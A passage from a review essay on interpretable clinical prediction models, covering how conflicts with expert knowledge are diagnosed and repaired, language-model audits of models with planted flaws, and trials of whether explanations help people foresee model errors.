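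Later work softens this result. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply published the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each false cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then taught the classifier to tell the two groups apart using the networks' explanations. On simple images of shapes, its accuracy on explanations from unseen networks was 71% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained information about the flaw that people often couldn't see. But the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same known flaw, and someone looking for an unknown flaw would not have those examples.

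*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an automated method that looks for shortcuts without being given a specific cue to check. The researchers planted five false cues in sets of sound recordings, and the classifiers learned to rely on four. The method clearly described three of these but reported the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. Four cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that automated methods can sometimes find a cue without being told what it is.

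A larger test from November 2026 comes closest to the bladder cancer problem. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a stroke trial with 19,435 patients. They then made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. Some underestimated a subgroup's risk, some reversed the effect of a risk factor, and some had an implausible jump. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could run each stroke model on inputs of its choice but could not see inside it. Liu and Yang asked it to report any problems, without giving it a list of directions or hinting that anyone had planted flaws.

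GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, usually in about 15 minutes. A conventional script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of risk factors with the established direction of each one's effect. The language model presumably relied on medical knowledge from its training. For well-studied diseases, a hospital may therefore no longer need a clinician to write out every expected direction before testing a model.

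The hospital would still need to check the results, because 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that were specific enough to test failed a check against the stroke model itself. About 15% of the reports described something that wasn't there. Most of the other failures were real irregularities too small to meet the threshold, nearly all of them small steps in the tree-based models.

Relationships are even harder to check when nobody has established their direction in advance. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 patterns in the unaltered models that were unexpected from medical knowledge. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features and 28% for a shorter list from an ordinary regression. GPT-6 Astra could describe very accurately what the stroke models had learned, but it took outcomes from new patients to show which of these patterns were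 real.

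## Deciding what a conflict means and repairing the model

A curve that contradicts expert opinion may be a mistake, an accurate record of a pattern a hospital should not act on, or a sign that the experts are wrong. The graph looks the same in all three cases, so anyone who finds a conflict needs to work out its cause before changing the model. The cause also determines which patients the model will get wrong.

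### Finding the cause

In medical data, treatment is the first thing to suspect, because sicker patients get more of it. One clue is a sudden step in a curve. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a less obvious clue in an additive model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dips at body temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspects that doctors first give these children a drug to lower the fever and wait, so some sepsis treatment starts too late for the model to count it. If the records include treatment, an analyst can test such a suspicion by comparing patients who received the same care. An effect that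 comes from treatment should shrink or reverse among them.

Missing-value codes and sparse data can both produce a sharp dip, but a code puts many patients at one exact value, while a sparse range has hardly any. Chang and colleagues attributed the drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332 to missing values that someone had filled in with the average. Zhong and colleagues studied a similar dip near 330 in intensive-care data. Of the 10,000 well-performing additive models they sampled, 7,012 had the dip, but in some of the others the curve jumped upwards at the same place. They suggest this happens because only about one case in 8,000 falls in that part of the curve, so its height barely affects the model's overall score. Counting the patients at exactly 332 would help decide between the two explanations. The remedy for filled-in averages is to recode the missing values, whereas a nearly empty range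 needs more data or a smoother curve.

Retraining on resamples of the same patients is a weaker check than it seems. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained three networks on resamples of one simulated group of patients. All three learned interactions between laboratory values that were not in the rule used to generate the data.

How researchers select their sample can also reverse a relationship. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether men with prostate cancer would be alive ten years after treatment. The researchers had to drop patients last seen alive before the ten years were up, but they kept patients who had died in that time. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with mild cancer die within ten years, and 30 of 100 with advanced cancer. If 40 of the mild survivors stop attending appointments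 while every advanced survivor keeps coming, the remaining data contain 20 deaths among 60 mild patients (33%) and 30 among 100 advanced ones (30%), so mild cancer looks more dangerous. Vallon and colleagues do not report such a reversal, but they did compare some features before and after filtering, which is an easy check. The average level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, was 13.1 in the original data and 9.9 in the final sample.

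A sign can also flip because the model lacks a feature. The table works through Lipton's vaccination example using the invented flu counts from earlier. The last column gives the weight a logistic regression would learn for vaccination if trained only on the people in that row.

| | Vaccinated people who got flu | Unvaccinated people who got flu | Vaccination weight (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
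| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | −0.81 |
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | −0.71 |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | +0.17 |

A model of everyone that also includes age would give vaccination a weight of about −0.8. If adding a plausible feature changes the sign like this, the original weight partly reflected that feature's effect. But adding features isn't always safe. A model that included antibody levels might give vaccination no weight, because the antibodies would already account for the protection.

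Finally, the expert may be wrong. In the sepsis model, the predicted risk was lowest for children who took about five fewer breaths a minute than the official normal rate for their age. Wang and colleagues judged the model to be right. They point out that the official range for adults is 12 to 20 breaths a minute, but healthy adults take 12 to 15.

### The same curve for an insurer and a doctor

Whether a model needs repair depends on its use as well as on the cause of the conflict. The pneumonia model predicts lower risk for patients with asthma, and its predicted risk also drops after age 100, yet Caruana calls the original model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and the asthma term helps predict that because patients with asthma will still go straight to intensive care. A doctor using the model to choose care needs to know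 what would happen to those patients without intensive care.

A repair made for the doctor can therefore make the model worse for the insurer. In the earlier invented example, removing the asthma term raised one patient's predicted risk from 9.5% to 13.6%. If the hospital keeps treating such patients as before, 9.5% remains the better estimate.

The right edit also depends on which errors do more harm. Only 19 of 5,000 children in a sample from the sepsis data had a systolic blood pressure more than 20 points below normal for their age, and many of those readings were probably faulty. The curve gave these children a lower risk than children with slightly higher pressure. The physician on the team raised their predicted risk, accepting false alarms on faulty readings to avoid missing a child with sepsis. Wang and colleagues add that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening,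 so they might prioritise lowering the predicted risk there.

### What each repair changes

| Repair | What it changes | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the term after training | Every patient gets zero points for the feature | Anything true in the term disappears too |
| Redraw part of a curve | Scores in the chosen range | The result depends on who draws it |
| Make a curve monotonic after training | Only the stretches that go the wrong way | A curve that is wrong throughout becomes flat |
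| Retrain with a monotonic constraint | Potentially every curve, because the others adjust | Other features can take over the forbidden effect |
| Remove the feature and retrain | Potentially every curve | Correlated features can bring the effect back |
| Correct or extend the data | Whatever the new data support | Slow, expensive and sometimes unethical |

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors make the first three repairs on screen. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to an edit that affects very few people. When they raised the predicted pneumonia risk of patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger people, overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. But there were two new false alarms among the 28 patients in that range, and the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

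The tool's monotonic repair uses isotonic regression, which merges neighbouring ranges wherever the score moves in the wrong direction. Suppose three ranges have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, with 100, 10 and 90 patients, and the score should never fall. The method gives the last two ranges their average score, weighted by number of patients, which is (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 90) / 100 = 0.32. The scores become 0.2, 0.32 and 0.32. The method repeats this until the score no longer falls anywhere.

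The monotonic repair changes the curve less than redrawing it as a straight line. The sepsis curve has a plateau for children breathing 8 to 28 times a minute more than normal. Breathing this fast is common in asthma and bronchiolitis, and those children are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. A straight line would have erased the plateau, so the team used the monotonic repair.

Other methods build the rule into training. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) presents an additive model that can also constrain a curve's curvature. A lender could use this to require each extra missed payment to matter less than the one before.

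### How a deleted effect comes back

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and 900 of them use an inhaler, as do 100 of the other patients. A model subtracts 0.4 points from a patient's risk score for asthma and nothing for inhaler use. If a developer removes the asthma feature and retrains the model, it will subtract about 0.36 points for inhaler use, because 90% of inhaler users have asthma and inhaler users therefore still die less often. The new model will still rate most patients with asthma as too safe, but it will no longer have an asthma graph where a doctor could notice the error.

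Caruana recommends keeping suspect features in the model during training, letting it become "as biased as it can be", and deleting or editing their terms afterwards. In the example, the inhaler term stays at zero when the developer sets the trained asthma term to zero. This works less well if training has split the effect between the two terms, for instance into −0.3 for asthma and −0.1 for inhalers. The developer can check for this by comparing the edited model's predictions for patients with asthma with its predictions for otherwise similar patients without it.

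Constraining a model during training carries a similar risk. The constrained bladder cancer model kept its accuracy by relying more on other features. If any of those features reflect how intensively doctors treated a patient, the model's predictions may still include part of the treatment effect.

New data from a randomised trial can address the cause directly, because chance decides who gets which treatment and sicker patients do not systematically receive more. *Beyond the ATE* (Piskorz, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to model how a treatment's effect varies with dose and time, in a form that experts can check and edit. The method also assumes that the timing of measurements does not depend on how ill a patient is. But a trial could not be used to find the right weight for asthma, because no hospital would send pneumonia patients with asthma home at random.

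### Redrawing an earthquake model

Hsiao and colleagues made extensive edits to their additive model of the Christchurch earthquake and measured the resulting loss in performance. The data cover 7,291 sites, of which 3,055 slid sideways. The model uses groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river. Besides the strange groundwater curve, it had strongly negative scores for sites with the most violent shaking, above 0.51 g (about half the acceleration of gravity), and a negative pair term for strong shaking with shallow groundwater. Only 35 training sites had that combination, and two of them slid.

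The researchers edited the trained model in three steps.

1. They took 100 evenly spaced points on the groundwater curve and discarded those that contradicted physics. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which can only go one way, to the rest, then did the same for shaking.
2. The S-shape fitted the river curve poorly, so they drew a single step by hand, reasoning that a riverbank gives the ground somewhere to slide and that this matters only close to the river.
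3. For each pair of these three features, they built a new heat map from the redrawn curves. They replaced a cell of the old map only where the two differed by more than 40% of the old map's range.

| Test result | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, as a share of all test sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed slides, as a share of all test sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

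The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong, including 78 new false alarms. One false alarm was at site 2639, which lies 90 metres from a river and shook hard but did not slide. The original model classified it correctly, largely because the pair term for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7 points. After the edit, that term contributed +3.2 points and the model predicted a slide. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong physical reason and that the edited model's reasoning is more trustworthy despite the error.

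That argument is plausible but untested. The edited curves agree with physics because the researchers discarded the points that didn't, so the agreement is not evidence that the model will predict better. If a missing feature such as soil type protected these sites, the original model should do worse in a city with different soil, and the edited one might do better. The held-out sites can't test this because they come from the same earthquake and city. The original model is clearly better at predicting which other sites in Christchurch slid.

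The researchers also left the model's most influential term unchanged during the repair. This term combined elevation and shaking, and it changed the score by an average of 0.78 points. Elevation has no clear physical effect on sliding and may stand in for soil or distance to a river, so the researchers had no expected relationship to enforce.

### Constraining a prostate cancer model

In the prostate cancer study, imposing expert knowledge barely reduced the model's performance. Vallon and colleagues had data on 85,432 patients, 74.9% of whom were alive ten years after surgery or radiation. They asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival if nothing else changed. They used the answers, and further discussion with one clinician, to choose nine features that should only ever lower survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, PSA, and two grades describing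 how abnormal the cancer cells look.

They then trained boosted trees on 23 features, with and without constraints on those nine. The unconstrained model's predicted survival rose and fell erratically as stage or PSA increased, even in ranges with plenty of patients, while the constrained model's never rose. Both models had an AUC of 0.77 when trained on 68,345 patients. They also trained both models on smaller samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two performed about equally with 300 or more patients.

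Vallon and colleagues tested whether boosted trees are so flexible that any constraint would be harmless. They reversed all nine constraints, so that older age or more advanced cancer could only raise predicted survival. This model did significantly worse than the unconstrained one at every sample size, so the clinicians' directions agreed with the data in a way that arbitrary rules would not.

However, the test reversed all nine at once, so it provides little evidence about any single belief. The bladder cancer constraints also caused no measurable loss of accuracy, although three of them contradicted the data. Accuracy may have stayed the same because the experts were right or because other features compensated for the constraints.

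The researchers also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model, which followed their rules. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, they compared two SHAP charts, one per model, showing the five most important features, and chose the one that seemed to show the better prediction. They picked the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so they showed no overall preference. They were slightly more likely to choose it when the two models' SHAP values differed more, with the odds rising by about a third for each extra unit of difference (p = 0.031).

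Vallon and colleagues see this as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could help train such models, but the overall result gives more reason for doubt. A plot of the whole curve makes a reversal easy to see, while a chart for one patient shows only that patient's place on the curve. Hospitals would probably learn more from clinicians by asking them which direction each curve should go, as the survey did.

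### Language models as reviewers of curves

Someone still has to notice the conflicts, and an additive model can have thousands of terms. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for them in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023). They converted each curve of a pneumonia model into a list of ranges and scores, gave GPT-4 one curve at a time and asked for anything surprising.

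GPT-4 flagged impossible negative levels of albumin, a blood protein, in the data. It also flagged a fall in risk at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and suggested that such patients were too few or received more aggressive care. It was wrong to flag as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, because very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients. The older GPT-3.5 invented five surprises about a pneumonia model that nobody had shown it. In a follow-up, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 read a value off a curve correctly in 64 of 75 attempts and GPT-3.5 in 3.

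Neither paper tested whether the surprises were real. The November 2026 audit of stroke models, in which GPT-6 Astra found nearly every planted flaw, came closer. Liu and Yang report that GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of its 69 successful attempts. But it also reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of unaltered models, which makes its ranking less useful for sorting a long list. In 11 of those audits, follow-up checks did not find the first listed problem in the model, though it may hold for one narrow patient profile.

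Additive models drew the most complaints, an average of 22.5 per audit versus 1.5 for logistic regression, largely because boosted curves consist of many small steps. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for (mispredicted groups, wrong directions and abrupt steps), so the audit doesn't show how well a language model finds a kind of flaw that nobody has described to it.

GPT-6 Astra was less reliable at repairs. In their simulation study, Liu and Yang trained a small network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all six attempts. They also asked it to raise the group's score by exactly 1.6 points and leave everyone else's unchanged. Without the tool or a stated tolerance, it added 0.8 points to every patient's score,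 which minimises the largest error for any one patient but is useless as a repair. With both, it raised the group's score by about 1.5 points but shifted other patients' scores by 0.2 on average. A short script matched that increase and shifted the others by 0.13.

### Whether editing hides discoveries

Many people want machine learning to find things experts don't know. If a hospital edits every curve that surprises its doctors, the model can only confirm what they already believe. A data scientist who tried GAM Changer had a related worry: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

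The same trial showed how much edits can depend on the editor. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model of loan repayment that scored applicants with almost no debt below those with moderate debt. Five thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five raised the scores of applicants with almost no debt anyway. One argued that other features already covered credit experience. The other did not want to punish people for having no debt, which is a judgement about fairness rather than about who repays.

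How much an editor would lose by deleting surprising relationships depends on how often they are true. In the stroke audit, only about one in nine of GPT-6 Astra's unexpected relationships held in later patients. Checking all 601 against the training data first left 103, and a third of those held. An ordinary regression scan did about as well after the same check and found most of the same relationships. A surprising curve is therefore weak evidence of a discovery, but deleting every one would discard some real relationships.

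To address the worry about careless editing, GAM Changer saves every edit with a timestamp and a note explaining the reason, and it lets users undo any edit. Wang and colleagues concede that this doesn't stop someone from adding a harmful bias. But it does preserve the original curve, so a hospital can remove a suspicious effect from the model it uses while researchers investigate whether the effect is real. A constraint imposed during training leaves no original curve, so the developer should first train and save an unconstrained version.

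The record also makes the edit testable. A hospital can run both versions on new patients without showing doctors the results, then compare the versions on the cases where they disagree. For the Christchurch model, the new cases would have to come from another earthquake. The comparison is fair only if the new cases resemble those the model is meant for. If patients with asthma still go straight to intensive care, the unedited pneumonia model would look better, even though using it to decide whom to send home would be dangerous.

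## Testing whether people can foresee a model's errors

Doctors can see every curve in a model and still not notice that one curve is dangerous. Researchers found most of the errors described so far because they were looking for them and had plenty of time, unlike a doctor who sees one prediction at a time while other patients wait. Only experiments on people can show whether a readable model helps them catch its mistakes.

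### Pricing apartments with a model's help

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear model. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The researchers presented the model in four ways. It used either two features (number of bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, including the number of bedrooms. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions matched on all but one apartment, so any difference in how the groups behaved on the others had to come from the presentation.

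The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Anyone who reads this can see that a bathroom adds $350,000 no matter how few bedrooms there are. The researchers used that weakness to choose two test cases. The first was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The second was an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, for which both models predicted $1.5 million. It has no true price, but people who priced it without a model gave lower estimates.

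In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and saw what each had sold for. They then priced twelve new apartments, the last two of which were unusual. Those who had a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. The paper's test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the other groups'. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On average, people would have done better by copying the model.

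On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's weights made estimates about $37,000 (0.19 standard deviations) closer to its inflated prediction than people who did not. The difference is small relative to the $1.5 million prediction, but it goes against the common belief that transparency helps people catch mistakes. The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is weaker, because one measure of how well people corrected the model showed a significant difference and another did not.

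### Why seeing the weights might hurt

The later experiments changed what people did before giving their final estimate. The table covers the three-bathroom apartment, with gaps calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment | What came before the final estimate | How much closer people who saw the weights stayed to the model's mistake (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | They guessed the model's prediction | 0.19 |
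| 2 (750 people, prices a tenth as high) | They guessed the model's prediction | 0.34 |
| 3 (1,000 people) | They priced every apartment before hearing of the model | 0.01 |
| 4 (about 400 people) | They saw the prediction without guessing it | 0.37 |
| 4 (about 400 others) | The same, plus a warning about the odd layout | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which the weights distract people so that they don't notice the apartment's strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction were still on the screen when they gave their own price. Those who saw the weights had guessed accurately, so they were looking at a figure that was too high. The others had guessed lower, apparently assuming that the model would allow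 for the odd layout.

In the third experiment, the screen showed people their own earlier price, and the gap disappeared. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the gap returned, so anchoring on the guess can't fully explain it. A red message asking people to consider the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the gap again. For another invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message reduced the gap from 0.35 to about 0.16, which is small enough to be due to chance.

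These results fit the overload account but don't establish it. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, whose display adds just three numbers, which is little extra information to process. Overload should also be worse with eight weights than with two, yet the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on catching mistakes. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the weights drew attention away from the apartment than any explanation of how they did so.

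The third experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to have people make their own judgement before they see the model's. A doctor could first write down a rough estimate of each patient's risk.

### Which errors people can learn to expect

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested which patterns of error people can learn from experience, without explanations. In their online game, objects move along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. A player who accepts Marvin's label earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. The player can instead press a button that gives the correct label but earns nothing. Accepting therefore pays only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. The researchers decided at random what counted as defective, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

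One player's Marvin was wrong only about small circles. The player soon learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

Players scored higher when one condition described all the errors, such as "red and square", than when they had to learn two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also did worse when the objects had more features. If Marvin made mistakes only within one group of objects, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100%, even when Marvin was sometimes right about that group, but the share stayed near 50% if Marvin was wrong on 85% of the group and 15% of everything else.

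The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the group, accepting a label earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players had little to gain from trusting Marvin there. The sample was also small, with 25 players in each condition. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so typical users may learn more slowly.

The players learned to predict which cases Marvin would get wrong without seeing how it worked. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if users can learn its errors more easily. The pneumonia model's mistake about asthma is the kind of simple error that players found easy to learn. But the players found out immediately whether Marvin had been right, and a hospital that keeps sending patients with asthma to intensive care may never get that feedback.

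### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour's team tested clinicians in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure, which can include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, the clinicians worked in 13 states and each saw six AI predictions. The trial also included three cases with systematically biased predictions.

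University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians made diagnoses with help from ordinary and biased models. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians saw only the predictions, while the others also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps didn't prevent this drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

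To catch the age bias from a heat map, a clinician has to realise that the model is relying on bone, that thin bone indicates old age, and that old age alone doesn't justify a diagnosis of pneumonia. A written rule such as "80 or over means pneumonia" would require only the last step. The trial is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to expose a bad model, but it didn't test a model that clinicians could read.

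A follow-up trial gives some idea of what would happen if someone could foresee nearly every wrong prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 259 clinicians to treat the same condition. Wrong predictions cut the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. For another group, the software hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

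Hiding the AI's incorrect predictions only partly restored accuracy. Clinicians also left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction didn't mean the AI had ruled the condition out. So a hospital that can identify unreliable predictions still has to test how its staff respond to being warned about them.

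### Newer trials, including language models

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, explanations added little to what people achieved with the AI's advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a small trial in which explanations also added little. The 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

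An average like this can hide two opposite effects. If an explanation only makes people agree with the AI more often, it helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong. A trial can't detect the harm if all the AI's advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations but used only cases where the advice was correct, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

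*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, May 2026) reports a small trial that is the closest to a test of readable models. The trial used an explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, so it learned implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. They also trained a comparison model on all the data. The 42 participants knew that the first model was imperfect. They studied its curves, practised on 16 cases with feedback, and then chose from six options the range of a feature where they thought the model was badly wrong. The correct answer was the range where the two models differed most.

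Participants chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Their own rental predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, while the model's were off by 121. This is modest evidence that laypeople can sometimes forecast which of a model's learned relationships will lead to errors. The study doesn't show whether the curves helped, because every participant saw them, and someone who had cycled in the wind but never seen the curves might also have picked the right range. Half the participants could question an assistant built on a language model and the rest had written guidance, but the two groups did about equally well. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that varies whether people see the curves.

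Language models can write fluent explanations even for wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. The last column is the difference between the two acceptance rates.

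| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' data, arguments on both sides and the full reasoning text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones equally well. The researchers nevertheless conclude that only arguments on both sides help, and that the other explanations merely persuade. The full reasoning text helped people recognise correct answers, but people who saw it accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about 7 points.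 Each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), another small study, found that explanations did not help participants when the AI was wrong. They were right in about 34% of those cases both before and after reading an explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62% after they read one.

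People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for these measurements. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said they could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations. But in the exam trial, people who found the full reasoning text helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly by people who found it unhelpful.

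### How to run such a test

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a 2026 research agenda from the University of Oxford, Barez proposes that a good explanation should let an expert identify when something is wrong. For example, a system explains that it linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common at the patient's age. The family doctor objects, knowing that this patient belongs to a group in which the assumption fails. By this criterion, an explanation fails if it makes people trust a wrong answer, even if they find the explanation satisfying. Barez suggests measuring the share of errors that experts detect and how efficiently they make decisions, but the agenda is a plan and has not yet shown that such a system works.

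The criterion needs two additions before it can test an error forecast. First, people must make the forecast before they see the model's output. The doctor in the example objects after seeing it, which is error detection. Second, the test must count false alarms, because a doctor who rejected every output would detect every error.

1. **Recruit the people who will do the job.** If emergency doctors will use the model, the participants should be emergency doctors, with as much time per patient as they have at work.
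2. **Plant errors.** The researcher trains some versions of the model on altered data, so that the location of each flaw is known, and leaves other versions unaltered. Several kinds of flaw are better than one, because a result from a single three-bathroom apartment may not hold for other mistakes.
3. **Collect the forecast before showing the output.** Participants see the patient and the explanation of how the model works, then say whether the model will be right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a similar order, with 20 practice trials followed by 20 in which people never see the AI's answer. Its participants predict what the AI will answer, however, not whether the answer will be correct.
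4. **Include a group without the explanation.** These doctors get the same patients, practice and time. The model's own confidence provides another baseline.
5. **Score hits and false alarms separately.** A hit is a wrong prediction that the participant flagged, and a false alarm is a correct one that the participant flagged.

Suppose the model is wrong about 10 of 40 patients.

| Participant | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 30) | Forecasts that were right | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
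|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0 points |
| Flags everybody | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0 points |
| Uses the curves | 8 | 12 | 65% | 40 points |

The participant who flags nobody has the most correct forecasts, so the last column is the better score.

Researchers also have to decide how common the errors should be. Half of the answers in the exam trial were wrong, which gives people many chances to catch an error but also favors those who are suspicious of the model in general. Suppose the participant who uses the curves keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates in a hospital where the model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. The participant would flag 40 of those 50, but also 380 of the 950 patients the model was right about. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct, and a busy department might soon ignore the flags.

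### Experts with time to read

Almost all of these trials tested people using a model case by case, and few asked anyone to audit one. An auditor can read every term before any patient is at risk, doesn't have to decide a particular case, and may know the field well enough to recognise an absurd relationship. Researchers found the asthma term under those conditions.

In the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design apartments that would fool the model because they had read its weights, and they note that this would have been much harder with a black box. They could predict the error from the $350,000 weight, but seeing that weight made it slightly harder for participants to correct the error. The researchers needed to find only one weakness, so their success doesn't show how many others an auditor would have missed.

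Auditors can tell users what they find. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers work out where a model fails and give its users short descriptions of how it performs on particular groups of cases. The red warning in the fourth apartment experiment was similar, and it shifted people's estimates away from the model's mistake by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly as much as hiding the weights did. But that warning appeared only when the layout really was odd, whereas an auditor's warnings would sometimes be wrong.

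None of these trials compared experts who had ample time to audit a readable model with experts who had only the data. The test proposed earlier for the supplier's sepsis model would make that comparison. Planting flaws in some copies of the model would also show how many the doctors missed, which accounts of successful audits can't show.

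## Predicting a neural network's behaviour from its internals

An auditor can read an additive model one graph at a time, but a large neural network is a very long list of learned numbers, so predicting its errors by inspection requires first finding something readable inside it. Researchers have done this in a few controlled experiments, and some of their predictions about unfamiliar inputs were right. It is less clear whether a part of a network has to cause a behaviour to be useful for predicting it, or whether the approach can work for the largest models.

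### The parts researchers look at

A trained network uses the same weights for every input, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, vary with the input. A neuron is a unit that produces a single activation.

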